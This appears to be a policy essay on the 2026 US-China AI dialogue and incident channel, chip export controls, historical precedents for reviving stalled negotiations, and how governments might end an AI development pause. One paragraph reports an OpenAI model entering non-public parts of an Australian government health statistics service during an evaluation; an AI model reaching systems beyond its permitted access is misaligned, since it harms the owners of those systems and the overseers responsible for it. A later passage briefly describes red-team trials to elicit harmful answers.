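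A larger difference is over the purpose of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). If both men meant what they said, China wants the talks to lead to international rules and the United States wants to prevent that.

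Trump seemed to want little from the talks. Before the summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete part of the September agreement. Its purpose is fairly clear: each government should be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own country's models causes a serious incident. Almost everything else about it is unknown. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. By 17 November, public statements had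 still not settled the threshold, who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said at the time that the two countries were still establishing the channel.

If the threshold for an alert is too low, each government has to tell its main rival about every embarrassing failure at its laboratories, and will soon stop doing so. A threshold that is too high may mean the first alert arrives after the damage. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would count. Staffing is also a problem, because Treasury officials run the dialogue, but an alert about hacking has to reach people who can call a laboratory or a military command at any hour.

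A recent case shows why it matters what governments must do after an alert. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If another model entered a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, the company would first have to notice and tell US officials. They would have to decide that the incident met the threshold and send an alert, and Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article about the channel, the researcher Christopher LaRoche noted that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The alerting side might have to hand over technical records or shut the model down, but neither government has said that it would.

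The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar gap after they set up their hotline in 1963. They filled part of it in 1971 with a separate agreement on which nuclear accidents each had to report.

Some people in Beijing wanted the November talks to cover the specifics. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been very short in September and that specific issues would have to wait for the next exchange. The account listed what it thought the two sides should settle, including a common scale for grading risks, which incidents to report, the deadline for reporting them and what information to share. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted the list, which also includes the question of what should happen to a side that fails to report. That goes beyond anything Bessent has described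 in public.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The Americans had kept export controls out of the AI discussion in September, but the controls became an issue again before the next summit. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

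The United States defends the controls by arguing that advanced chips in Chinese hands threaten national security and that companies were getting around the earlier rules. In reply, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the new rule violated understandings between the two leaders. On 1 December the ministry called the rule an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to 蕭's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (Anews, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain" three days later. China has meanwhile proposed its own export controls on some AI tools.

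From Beijing's point of view, the chip controls work much like a development pause imposed on China alone, without its consent. Keeping the two subjects separate, as Greer does, therefore suits Washington better than Beijing. Even so, China accepted the separation in September and did not walk away in November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued the rule, and left the chip dispute open. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

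The American accounts go further than the Chinese ones but give few details. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day he announced "joint guardrails", a change from his position in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent then said on television that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. The American broadcaster VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

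### Did the November exchange take place?

The dialogue planned for November probably did not take place on time, although the evidence is incomplete. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

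The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had formally confirmed the AI exchange for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. Neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that date or, by early December, to have reported that the meeting happened.

They may have met without announcing it, but both governments had been quick to announce other meetings. Talks on farm trade ended on 24 November, and China's commerce ministry reported them the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists working meetings in Washington and Shanghai that the two militaries publicised that month. An AI exchange would have been at least as newsworthy. On 25 November, two days before the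 reported date, Washington also announced a plan for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which probably made scheduling harder.

Both governments could still count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange and say they kept to the agreement. That would meet the deadline without settling anything about the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

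### Geneva and the new dialogue on the four-part test

| Requirement | Geneva, May 2024 | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to decide something | No; officials met to exchange views | Partly; the dialogue exchanges views, but officials also have to set up the channel |
| Text to amend | No public draft | Short statements from each government; no public draft of rules for the channel |
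| Authority to agree | No sign that delegates could settle anything | Probably; Bessent and He prepared an outline that their presidents endorsed within a week |
| Means of checking | None | None that either government has announced |

Neither dialogue passes, but the new one comes closer. Its main advantage, as far as outsiders can judge, is the authority of its leaders. Bessent and He turned a proposal into an announcement by both governments in five days. But their authority has limits. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices", meaning that one department may restrict chips while another negotiates.

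The understanding on military decisions is weakest on the last requirement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and the two still have to decide which operations it covers. The incident channel could do better because officials can test whether the other side answers, and if a government failed to report a serious incident that later became public, the other government would know it had not been told.

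### Shared fear, trade, or new ministries?

The timing suggests that fear helped restart the talks. Trump's officials showed little interest in the dialogue for more than a year, then began to discuss it within weeks of the alarm over Mythos. Sullivan, who had no reason to flatter his successors, also thought their attitude changed in those weeks. But fear explains the American reversal better than the Chinese response. In September China's foreign ministry dismissed calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", and Chinese delegates in Geneva had taken a similar view of such concerns.

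Beijing also had reason to agree because Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times. An AI dialogue is a way to please Trump, who values personal diplomacy, and it commits China to very little. China's response to the chip rule supports this reading. The government protested, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing is relying on Trump to hold off further controls. The wish for stability cannot explain the restart by itself, because the two leaders already had a trade truce after Busan in October 2025 and the AI talks stayed dormant for another half a year.

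The move to the economic ministries came too late to have caused the restart, because the governments had decided to talk by May. It probably helped them meet, since the trade negotiators were going to New York anyway. It may also have made it easier to keep the chip dispute out of the AI discussion, because Chinese officials can now complain about export controls to the same Americans in the trade talks.

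The most likely explanation combines these factors. Mythos changed minds in Washington, the trade relationship gave Beijing a reason to accept, and the trade talks provided a time and place. It is uncertain how much each factor mattered, because most of the evidence comes from officials describing their own motives and there is only one restart to study.

The next few weeks may help explain why the talks restarted. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and the two governments are still negotiating an extension. If the truce ends and the AI dialogue continues, shared fear was probably more important than it now appears. If both stop together, the AI talks will have been vulnerable because of the same arrangement that made them easy to restart.

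## What keeps a suspended process alive until it resumes?

When the US-China talks on AI lapsed in 2024, officials had almost nothing to return to. Other processes have survived breaks that were as long or much longer because someone continued part of the work. Governments have six main ways to arrange this, and most processes that survive use several.

The easiest measure is to make a named person or office responsible for the restart. Otherwise each government can wait for another to suggest a date, particularly if suggesting one looks like weakness. A chair or secretariat can propose the date on everyone's behalf and usually knows which delegates were ready to compromise. Keeping the draft also takes little effort, but negotiators in the plastics talks found that it helps only if the parties agree on which draft to keep.

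Technical groups can keep meeting on questions that need no political decision, such as how to measure something or what equipment would detect it. These meetings keep specialists in touch with one another and with the subject. But government scientists usually need instructions to attend, so somebody has to authorise the group before relations get too bad.

In unofficial meetings, known as Track Two, experts and former officials from rival countries discuss terms their governments aren't ready to propose, then report back privately. R. David Edelman, a former American official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results. He adds that serving officials rarely have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies.

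Interim rules of conduct are promises about how the parties will behave during the break. They make it less likely that a new provocation will prevent a return to talks, but they are hard for one party to keep up alone. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban talks from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), no other nuclear power responded, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 19 months. In AI, the incident channel between Washington and Beijing could serve a similar purpose to interim rules if the two governments agree on how to use it.

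Finally, somebody has to pay for staff, travel and interpreters. That money is easier to secure before the break, because few finance ministries want to fund a process that isn't meeting.

### US-China military talks, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling talks between regional commanders, regular defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. Relations got worse in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In June his successor, Li Shangfu, refused a meeting in Singapore. The United States had imposed sanctions on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. China dismissed him in October 2023, which removed one obstacle to talks.

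American officials used Track Two meetings to float ideas about how military talks with China might resume, at what level and on which topics, according to Sarah Beran in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. Beran, who was the top China official on the US National Security Council at the time, says the officials then took the ideas back into formal channels and negotiated. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved the restart in Woodside in November 2023, at the meeting where they also agreed to talk about AI.

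Even with the presidents' approval, the channels returned one at a time, and the full restart took about ten months. The two countries' top generals spoke by video in December 2023, and defence officials held their policy talks in Washington in January 2024. The maritime safety meeting followed in Hawaii in April, and the regional commanders spoke in September, more than two years after the break.

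Beran's account is the main evidence that Track Two helped, but she has a stake in the claim because she is about to lead an organisation that runs such meetings. Her account is still believable. Two governments can get stuck on details like rank and agenda, and neither has to make a public concession if former officials work these out first.

The AI talks show that an unofficial channel is not enough. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been running a dialogue on AI and national security for about five years when officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass of Brookings still calls the official round "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The experts had ideas to offer, but the governments had not prepared. Hass also says that the unofficial dialogue progressed unevenly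 and that some of its meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

Unofficial "Track Two" dialogue may have helped with the narrower problem of human control of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told KPBS that years of this quiet work made possible the 2024 statement on the subject by Presidents Biden and Xi. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in another dialogue, thinks these meetings can "buy time" but need some support from both governments. Some participants say the Trump administration has engaged less with the dialogues than its predecessors did.

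### The biological weapons conference, 2001 to 2002

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1994 its members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate one. The group worked for more than six years, but in July 2001 the United States rejected its draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

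The treaty's fifth review conference opened in Geneva that November. On the last day, 7 December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other delegations refused, which left no chance of consensus on a final declaration. The conference's president, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, suspended the meeting to prevent outright failure, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The delegates agreed by consensus to break and return on 11 November 2002, according to the interim report cited in *The Resumed Fifth BTWC Review Conference* (Pearson and Sims, 2002).

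The conference therefore had a president, a date and a written record in place for when it resumed. Tóth spent much of the year consulting governments. Outsiders also helped. Pugwash (2014), an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, describes a workshop on what the resumed session might decide, including which topics the treaty's members could discuss at future meetings.

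The conference produced little besides plans for future meetings. Boyd (2002), in *BWC Review Conference Meets, Avoids Verification Issues*, reports that 94 countries returned and agreed to meet every year until the next review conference in 2006. They had reserved two weeks but finished in five days. Experts would meet for two weeks before each annual meeting, according to Frontline's *The American writ*, which said the results could be a political commitment at best. The topics included national laws, the security of dangerous germs and codes of conduct for scientists, but not verification.

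Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, called the outcome a modest agreement after a year of "cooling off". Sims (2003), in *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums*, complained that the conference had adopted a single decision and abandoned all its other responsibilities. Both descriptions are fair. Tóth kept the meetings going but could not rescue the protocol negotiation, because the most powerful member no longer wanted a protocol and the conference worked by consensus.

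The meetings led to a few further steps. In 2006 the members created a support unit with three staff and continued the yearly meetings. In 2022, two decades after the resumed session, they set up a working group whose subjects included compliance and verification.

### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

A ban on nuclear tests is hard to check because an underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. Governments argued for decades about whether seismologists could reliably tell the two apart. Experts met occasionally in Geneva between 1958 and 1973. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that after the last of these meetings, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted one group to work continuously under a political mandate.

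On 22 July 1976, the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. Its task was to design a monitoring system made up of seismic stations, links for sharing data, and centres to analyse it. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, East Germany and Poland. They chose their own leaders and had only two chairs in twenty years, and Frode Ringdal of Norway was the group's scientific secretary throughout.

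The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began separate talks on a test ban in 1977. After Ronald Reagan won the presidential election in November 1980, the United States asked to suspend them, and they never resumed. The scientists could carry on because their mandate came from the Geneva conference, not from the three-power talks. By August 1991 they were holding their 32nd session, according to a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991).

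The group also ran three worldwide tests. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, scientists at the Norwegian institute that contributed to all three, describe them in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Test | Participation | Data centres | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Equipment and standards needed more work |
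| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | A treaty would need only one centre |
| January 1995–2000 | 60 countries by the end, with 133 stations | Arlington | The software became the treaty organisation's first seismic processing system |

For its first ten years the group moved slowly, partly because the Soviet delegation preferred small steps. In July 1986, the year after Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador proposed much wider use of full seismic recordings in place of the brief summaries stations had been sending. Soviet experts also began attending workshops outside Geneva. By March 1989 the group had redesigned the system. The group could make use of the political change quickly because its scientists already knew one another and had a design to improve.

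When formal negotiations on a treaty began in January 1994, the group had a design but not a finished system, although accounts sometimes imply otherwise. Members presented the design to the negotiators in March, and the full test started only in January 1995 and ran alongside the talks. The group's work was still a large advantage. The negotiators took most of the treaty's 50 main seismic stations from the test network and based the treaty's data centre on the group's model.

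The treaty also covers sound waves in the air and oceans and radioactive traces, but countries had little shared experience with those methods. Ringdal and colleagues write that experts first had to reach a common understanding of what each method could do. They still agreed on all the networks by 1996, so eighteen years of preparation was probably more than a treaty required. However, the designers of the newer networks could copy much of the seismic one.

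Countries paid for the work voluntarily. The United States contributed the most, including the data centre in Arlington, which employed about 50 people and cost an estimated $30 million a year. The Norwegian institute could not afford to host a centre. The arrangement worked because the United States wanted to monitor Soviet explosions whether or not there was a treaty, a motive that few technical groups can count on.

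The UN General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty in September 1996, but the treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) nevertheless presents the group as a prime example for future work on verifying disarmament.

### Organisations that meet without doing their work

Not every group that keeps meeting will turn out as well as the seismologists' did. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, the political scientist Julia Gray (2018) measured how often international organisations carry on without achieving much. She used data from 1948 to 2013 on 70 organisations that were meant to promote free trade among their members.

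Gray classified each organisation as alive, a "zombie" or dead in each year. It was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicts from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language or border. It was a zombie if it stayed active but trade fell short of that level. It was dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations listed it as inactive or left it out. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

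The living organisations tended to have better staff and more freedom to act. Gray could not measure staff quality directly, and instead used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in a difficult city. Organisations based in such cities were more likely to be zombies. This held after Gray allowed for the members' wealth and conflicts, though this correlation can't prove that moving a secretariat to a nicer city would revive the organisation.

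The percentages do not apply to AI forums, because Gray studied organisations with offices, budgets and a goal that trade figures could measure, and most AI forums have none of these. Trade is also a rough measure of an economic organisation's success. The West African group ECOWAS did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeping organisation. Still, if more than a third of such organisations can keep operating without progress, a full calendar of AI meetings is weak evidence of progress.

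A stagnant organisation can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African countries, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused to take its turn as president. It met in full again in 2012, and Gray's data list it as alive the next year. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), argues that stagnation is not always failure, because continued meetings can preserve an organisation's legal authority and institutional memory. The yearly biological weapons meetings arguably preserved both until the members were willing to discuss verification again.

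### Could an AI body do what the seismologists did?

Two existing bodies do technical work on AI for several governments. One, the International AI Safety Report, reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides its secretariat. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026.

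The other body, a network of government institutes that test AI models, started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names.

| | Group of Scientific Experts | International AI Safety Report | Institutes' network |
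|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Government-appointed scientists from both Cold War blocs | Over 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 countries and international bodies | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, as of December 2025 |
| The main rivals | The US and the Soviet Union both took part | China backed the 2026 edition; the US did not | The US belongs; China does not |
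| Task | Design and test a monitoring system | Summarise evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards, without recommending policy | Develop and compare methods of testing advanced models |
| Link to a negotiation | Reported to the disarmament conference | Informs the AI summits | None |

The network's work is closer to that of the seismologists. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results, much as the seismic centres compared their readings of the same earthquakes. But its members all come from one side of the rivalry, so it can't build much trust across it. The report has a wider membership, but its experts review published research and do not build or test anything. The UN's Scientific Panel has a firmer mandate than either, but it also only assesses evidence.

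The most promising arrangement would probably be a new group that uses the network's methods and includes Chinese members. It could start modestly, for example by having American and Chinese evaluators test the same publicly available model and explain any differences in their results. This would go only slightly beyond the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expects in the official dialogue.

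Such a group would have more trouble getting access than the seismologists did. A station in Norway could record a Soviet explosion 4,000 kilometres away without Soviet permission. To test an unreleased AI model, evaluators need access from the company that built it, and that company may suspect the other country's institute of spying. Evaluators can test publicly available models without this access, but these are not the models governments worry about most.

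### Does technical work let governments avoid decisions?

Many people who want binding agreements distrust technical groups because, as long as experts are meeting, ministers can say that work is under way and a decision would be premature. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal made a related complaint about a 1974 treaty that limited the size of nuclear tests. According to UNIDIR, she thought it gave the public an image of restraint while it "strangles all attempts" to reach a total ban.

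The military talks provide little support for this worry. The Track Two meetings were private, so neither government could point to them as progress, and the presidents approved a restart within 15 months of the break.

The biological weapons case supports it much better. Experts met year after year on useful subjects while governments avoided the central one, verification. But the meetings did not cause the deadlock, because the United States had rejected the verification protocol more than a year before governments agreed to hold them. If governments had not agreed to the meetings in November 2002, they would probably have held none until 2006 and still had no verification agreement.

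The seismologists' record is harder to judge. The Reagan administration sent experts to the group while it opposed a test ban, so taking part clearly did not commit a government to anything. American opponents of a ban also argued for years that nobody could reliably detect small Soviet tests, and unfinished research made that claim easier to make. The argument weakened in the mid-1980s, when American and Soviet scientists outside the official group placed seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries and showed that such stations could detect a muffled one-kiloton explosion. According to UNIDIR, the American weapons laboratories then relied more on the argument that they needed tests to keep existing weapons safe and reliable.

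Political decisions restarted the test-ban negotiations. The Soviet Union stopped testing again in October 1991, and France followed in April 1992. In October 1992 Congress forced President George H. W. Bush to halt testing for nine months, which he called "highly objectionable". The same law required the government to seek a treaty by September 1996. UNIDIR considers these halts crucial to bringing the countries into negotiations. The seismologists had no such influence, but there is no good evidence that they delayed the talks either, since the governments that opposed a ban had military reasons for doing so.

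The most important factor was whether the experts could work on the question that divided the governments. The seismologists' mandate was verification, the main technical dispute over a test ban, so governments could use their results as soon as the politics changed. The biological weapons experts had to leave verification out. In AI, the hardest question of this kind is how one country could check what another country's laboratories are building. Neither the Safety Report nor the institutes' network has a mandate to design a system for this.

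## If AI development is itself paused, how would governments decide on a restart?

Governments that agreed to pause AI development would eventually have to decide whether to extend, loosen or end the pause, and they would need an active forum to do so. If the forum had lapsed, as the US-China dialogue did in 2024, the outcome would depend on the wording of the agreement. The limits would expire on any end date it set, even if the danger had grown. If it set no date, they would stay in force even if the danger had passed.

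Before restarting AI development, rival governments would have to agree on what they were waiting for, and later on whether it had happened. A company that pauses by itself doesn't need such an agreement, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which both held back some training in 2026, could each end their pause alone.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have paused a line of research and restarted it at least once. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and some feared that an altered bacterium could spread disease. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, they recommended a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines,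 and an international conference. The journal *Science* published their recommendations in a letter that July. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The meeting's published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), says they met to review progress and discuss how to deal with the hazards. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk of each experiment, and that a few experiments should wait. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. The moratorium lasted about seven months, but the formal rules came almost two years after it began.

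Governments could propose a process for ending the pause when they propose the pause itself, as happened in this case. The letter that called for the pause also called for a conference to review it and a committee to write the rules, so nobody had to negotiate how to end the pause after it had begun.

Governments could copy little else from the biologists' moratorium. The biologists were a small group who published their results and depended largely on public grants, so a laboratory that ignored the moratorium risked its reputation and its funding. No funder has similar power over the United States and China. The biologists also gave up little by waiting, because their industry did not exist yet. Stanford University applied for the basic patent during the moratorium, in November 1974. And the letter could restrain only people who were willing to listen. In the same years the Soviet Union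 was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. During an AI pause, each government would fear that the other was running a hidden project of that kind.

### How existing treaties end

Governments could look for a model in the many existing agreements to limit dangerous technologies. Finke (2026) surveyed nine of them in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none defines a point at which its purpose is fulfilled and the treaty ends. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

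| Treaty | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until two years after a member gave notice | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
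| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | Nobody has withdrawn |
| START, on US and Soviet nuclear weapons, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | It expired in 2009; its successor, New START, expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No end date | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
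| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but no nuclear power has joined |

This result makes sense because most of these treaties contain limits that their members hoped to keep permanently, such as a ban on biological weapons. Most supporters of a pause in AI development want development to continue eventually, so a pause agreement would need terms for ending the pause, which these treaties lack.

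### Four criteria for loosening a pause

Finke assumes that the pause is a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. In this scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement, some weaker countries have not, and no signatory can switch off another's chips. The main deterrent to cheating is the damage it would do to a government's reputation. In principle, the parties can loosen such a pause simply by raising the cap, probably in several steps. A relaxation condition is a condition that triggers one of these steps when it is met.

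Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, here in order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition comes true only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or somebody tries to prolong the pause.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has come true.
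4. Precedent: earlier agreements have used something similar with success.

The order depends on what governments believe. Finke supposes that they fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear led them to accept international inspectors at nuclear plants. Frightened governments would give up some sovereignty. If they also expected large economic gains from AI, they would want an accurate signal that it was safe to go on. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. With a wider lead, the United States could insist more strongly on accuracy.

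The assumption about fear is reasonable for the situation Finke describes, because leaders with little interest in slowing AI down would hardly sign a development pause. It doesn't fit the governments of 2026, since neither Beijing nor Washington showed much interest in a slowdown. Leaders like theirs would probably put sovereignty first and prefer short terms and easy exits.

### Seven types of condition

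| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
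| Conditions that the parties write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgements, not measurements. No type scores well on everything, and the most accurate one has almost no precedent.

An agreement with no condition for restarting would suit people who think that nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI. Governments would have little to misjudge, but one that changed its mind would need everyone else's consent. A fixed time limit makes it clear when the pause ends, but the date has no connection with the state of AI safety. A withdrawal clause has a similar weakness, because a government may leave for reasons that have little to do with whether AI has become safer.

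Governments could base the decision on the number of AI-related incidents. One public database that Finke cites lists 370 for 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. But somebody who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents on purpose. And a period with few incidents under a cap would show only that people can manage the models they already have, which is poor evidence that they could manage much stronger ones.

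A global development project would address the race to develop AI. Companies often say they would slow down if their rivals did, and a single project could set its own pace. But governments would first have to create an organisation that might become more powerful than any of them. If restarting required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

Preparedness covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other shocks. It gets the only high grade for accuracy, but the parties would have to decide what to ask their experts. They could ask a council to estimate the chance that unrestricted AI would cause a catastrophe in the next 25 years. Governments might then disagree with the council about how to weigh unemployment against extinction, and they would resent leaving that decision to it.

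Narrower tests would leave less to the panel's discretion. Researchers might have to prove mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or identify all the internal features that explain a model's answers. Another option is to hire people to try to make a model give harmful answers. Finke describes one such trial, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the private trial had been a relaxation condition with that pass mark, governments would have raised the cap based on a result that the public challenge soon overturned.

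The last type leaves the terms of a restart to be decided later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to research on the ozone layer without promising to cut any chemical, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order for AI. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, the limits would apply from the first day, and the parties would then work out how to loosen them.

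### The fifth year

Finke recommends a combination of these types. The agreement runs for five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the pause. These must cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society. The parties then have to accept the conditions, and if they cannot, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party can also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

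Suppose such an agreement took effect in January 2028. The new organisation might need two years to hire staff and win some trust, and propose conditions in 2031. The agreement's term would end in January 2033. If the parties accepted the conditions, the cap would rise when the organisation found that they had been met. If the parties wanted more time, they could extend the agreement to January 2035, but Finke does not provide for a second extension.

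The difficult case arises if Washington and Beijing agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. The most natural reading is that the limits would then end, because their term would have run out. This puts the government most eager to resume in the strongest position. During 2032 it could announce that it would accept only lax conditions, and the others would have to choose between those and no limits. Finke requires the parties' consent so that the organisation cannot impose conditions that are too strict or too lax, but this protects better against strict ones, because a government that rejected conditions as too lax would probably get something even laxer. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide for everyone. That would stop a small country from blocking the next phase, but it would not help if the United States or China refused.

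The withdrawal clause adds to the pressure. Finke arrives at a notice period of four months by imagining that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap. The fastest anyone has built a data centre of this kind is about four months, so a longer notice period could let that country catch up. Nearly three-quarters of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements are longer than four months. In effect, each government would commit itself for four months at a time. Countries rarely use such clauses, as the nine treaties show, but most of those treaties do not require a great power to hold back a technology that it expects to transform its economy.

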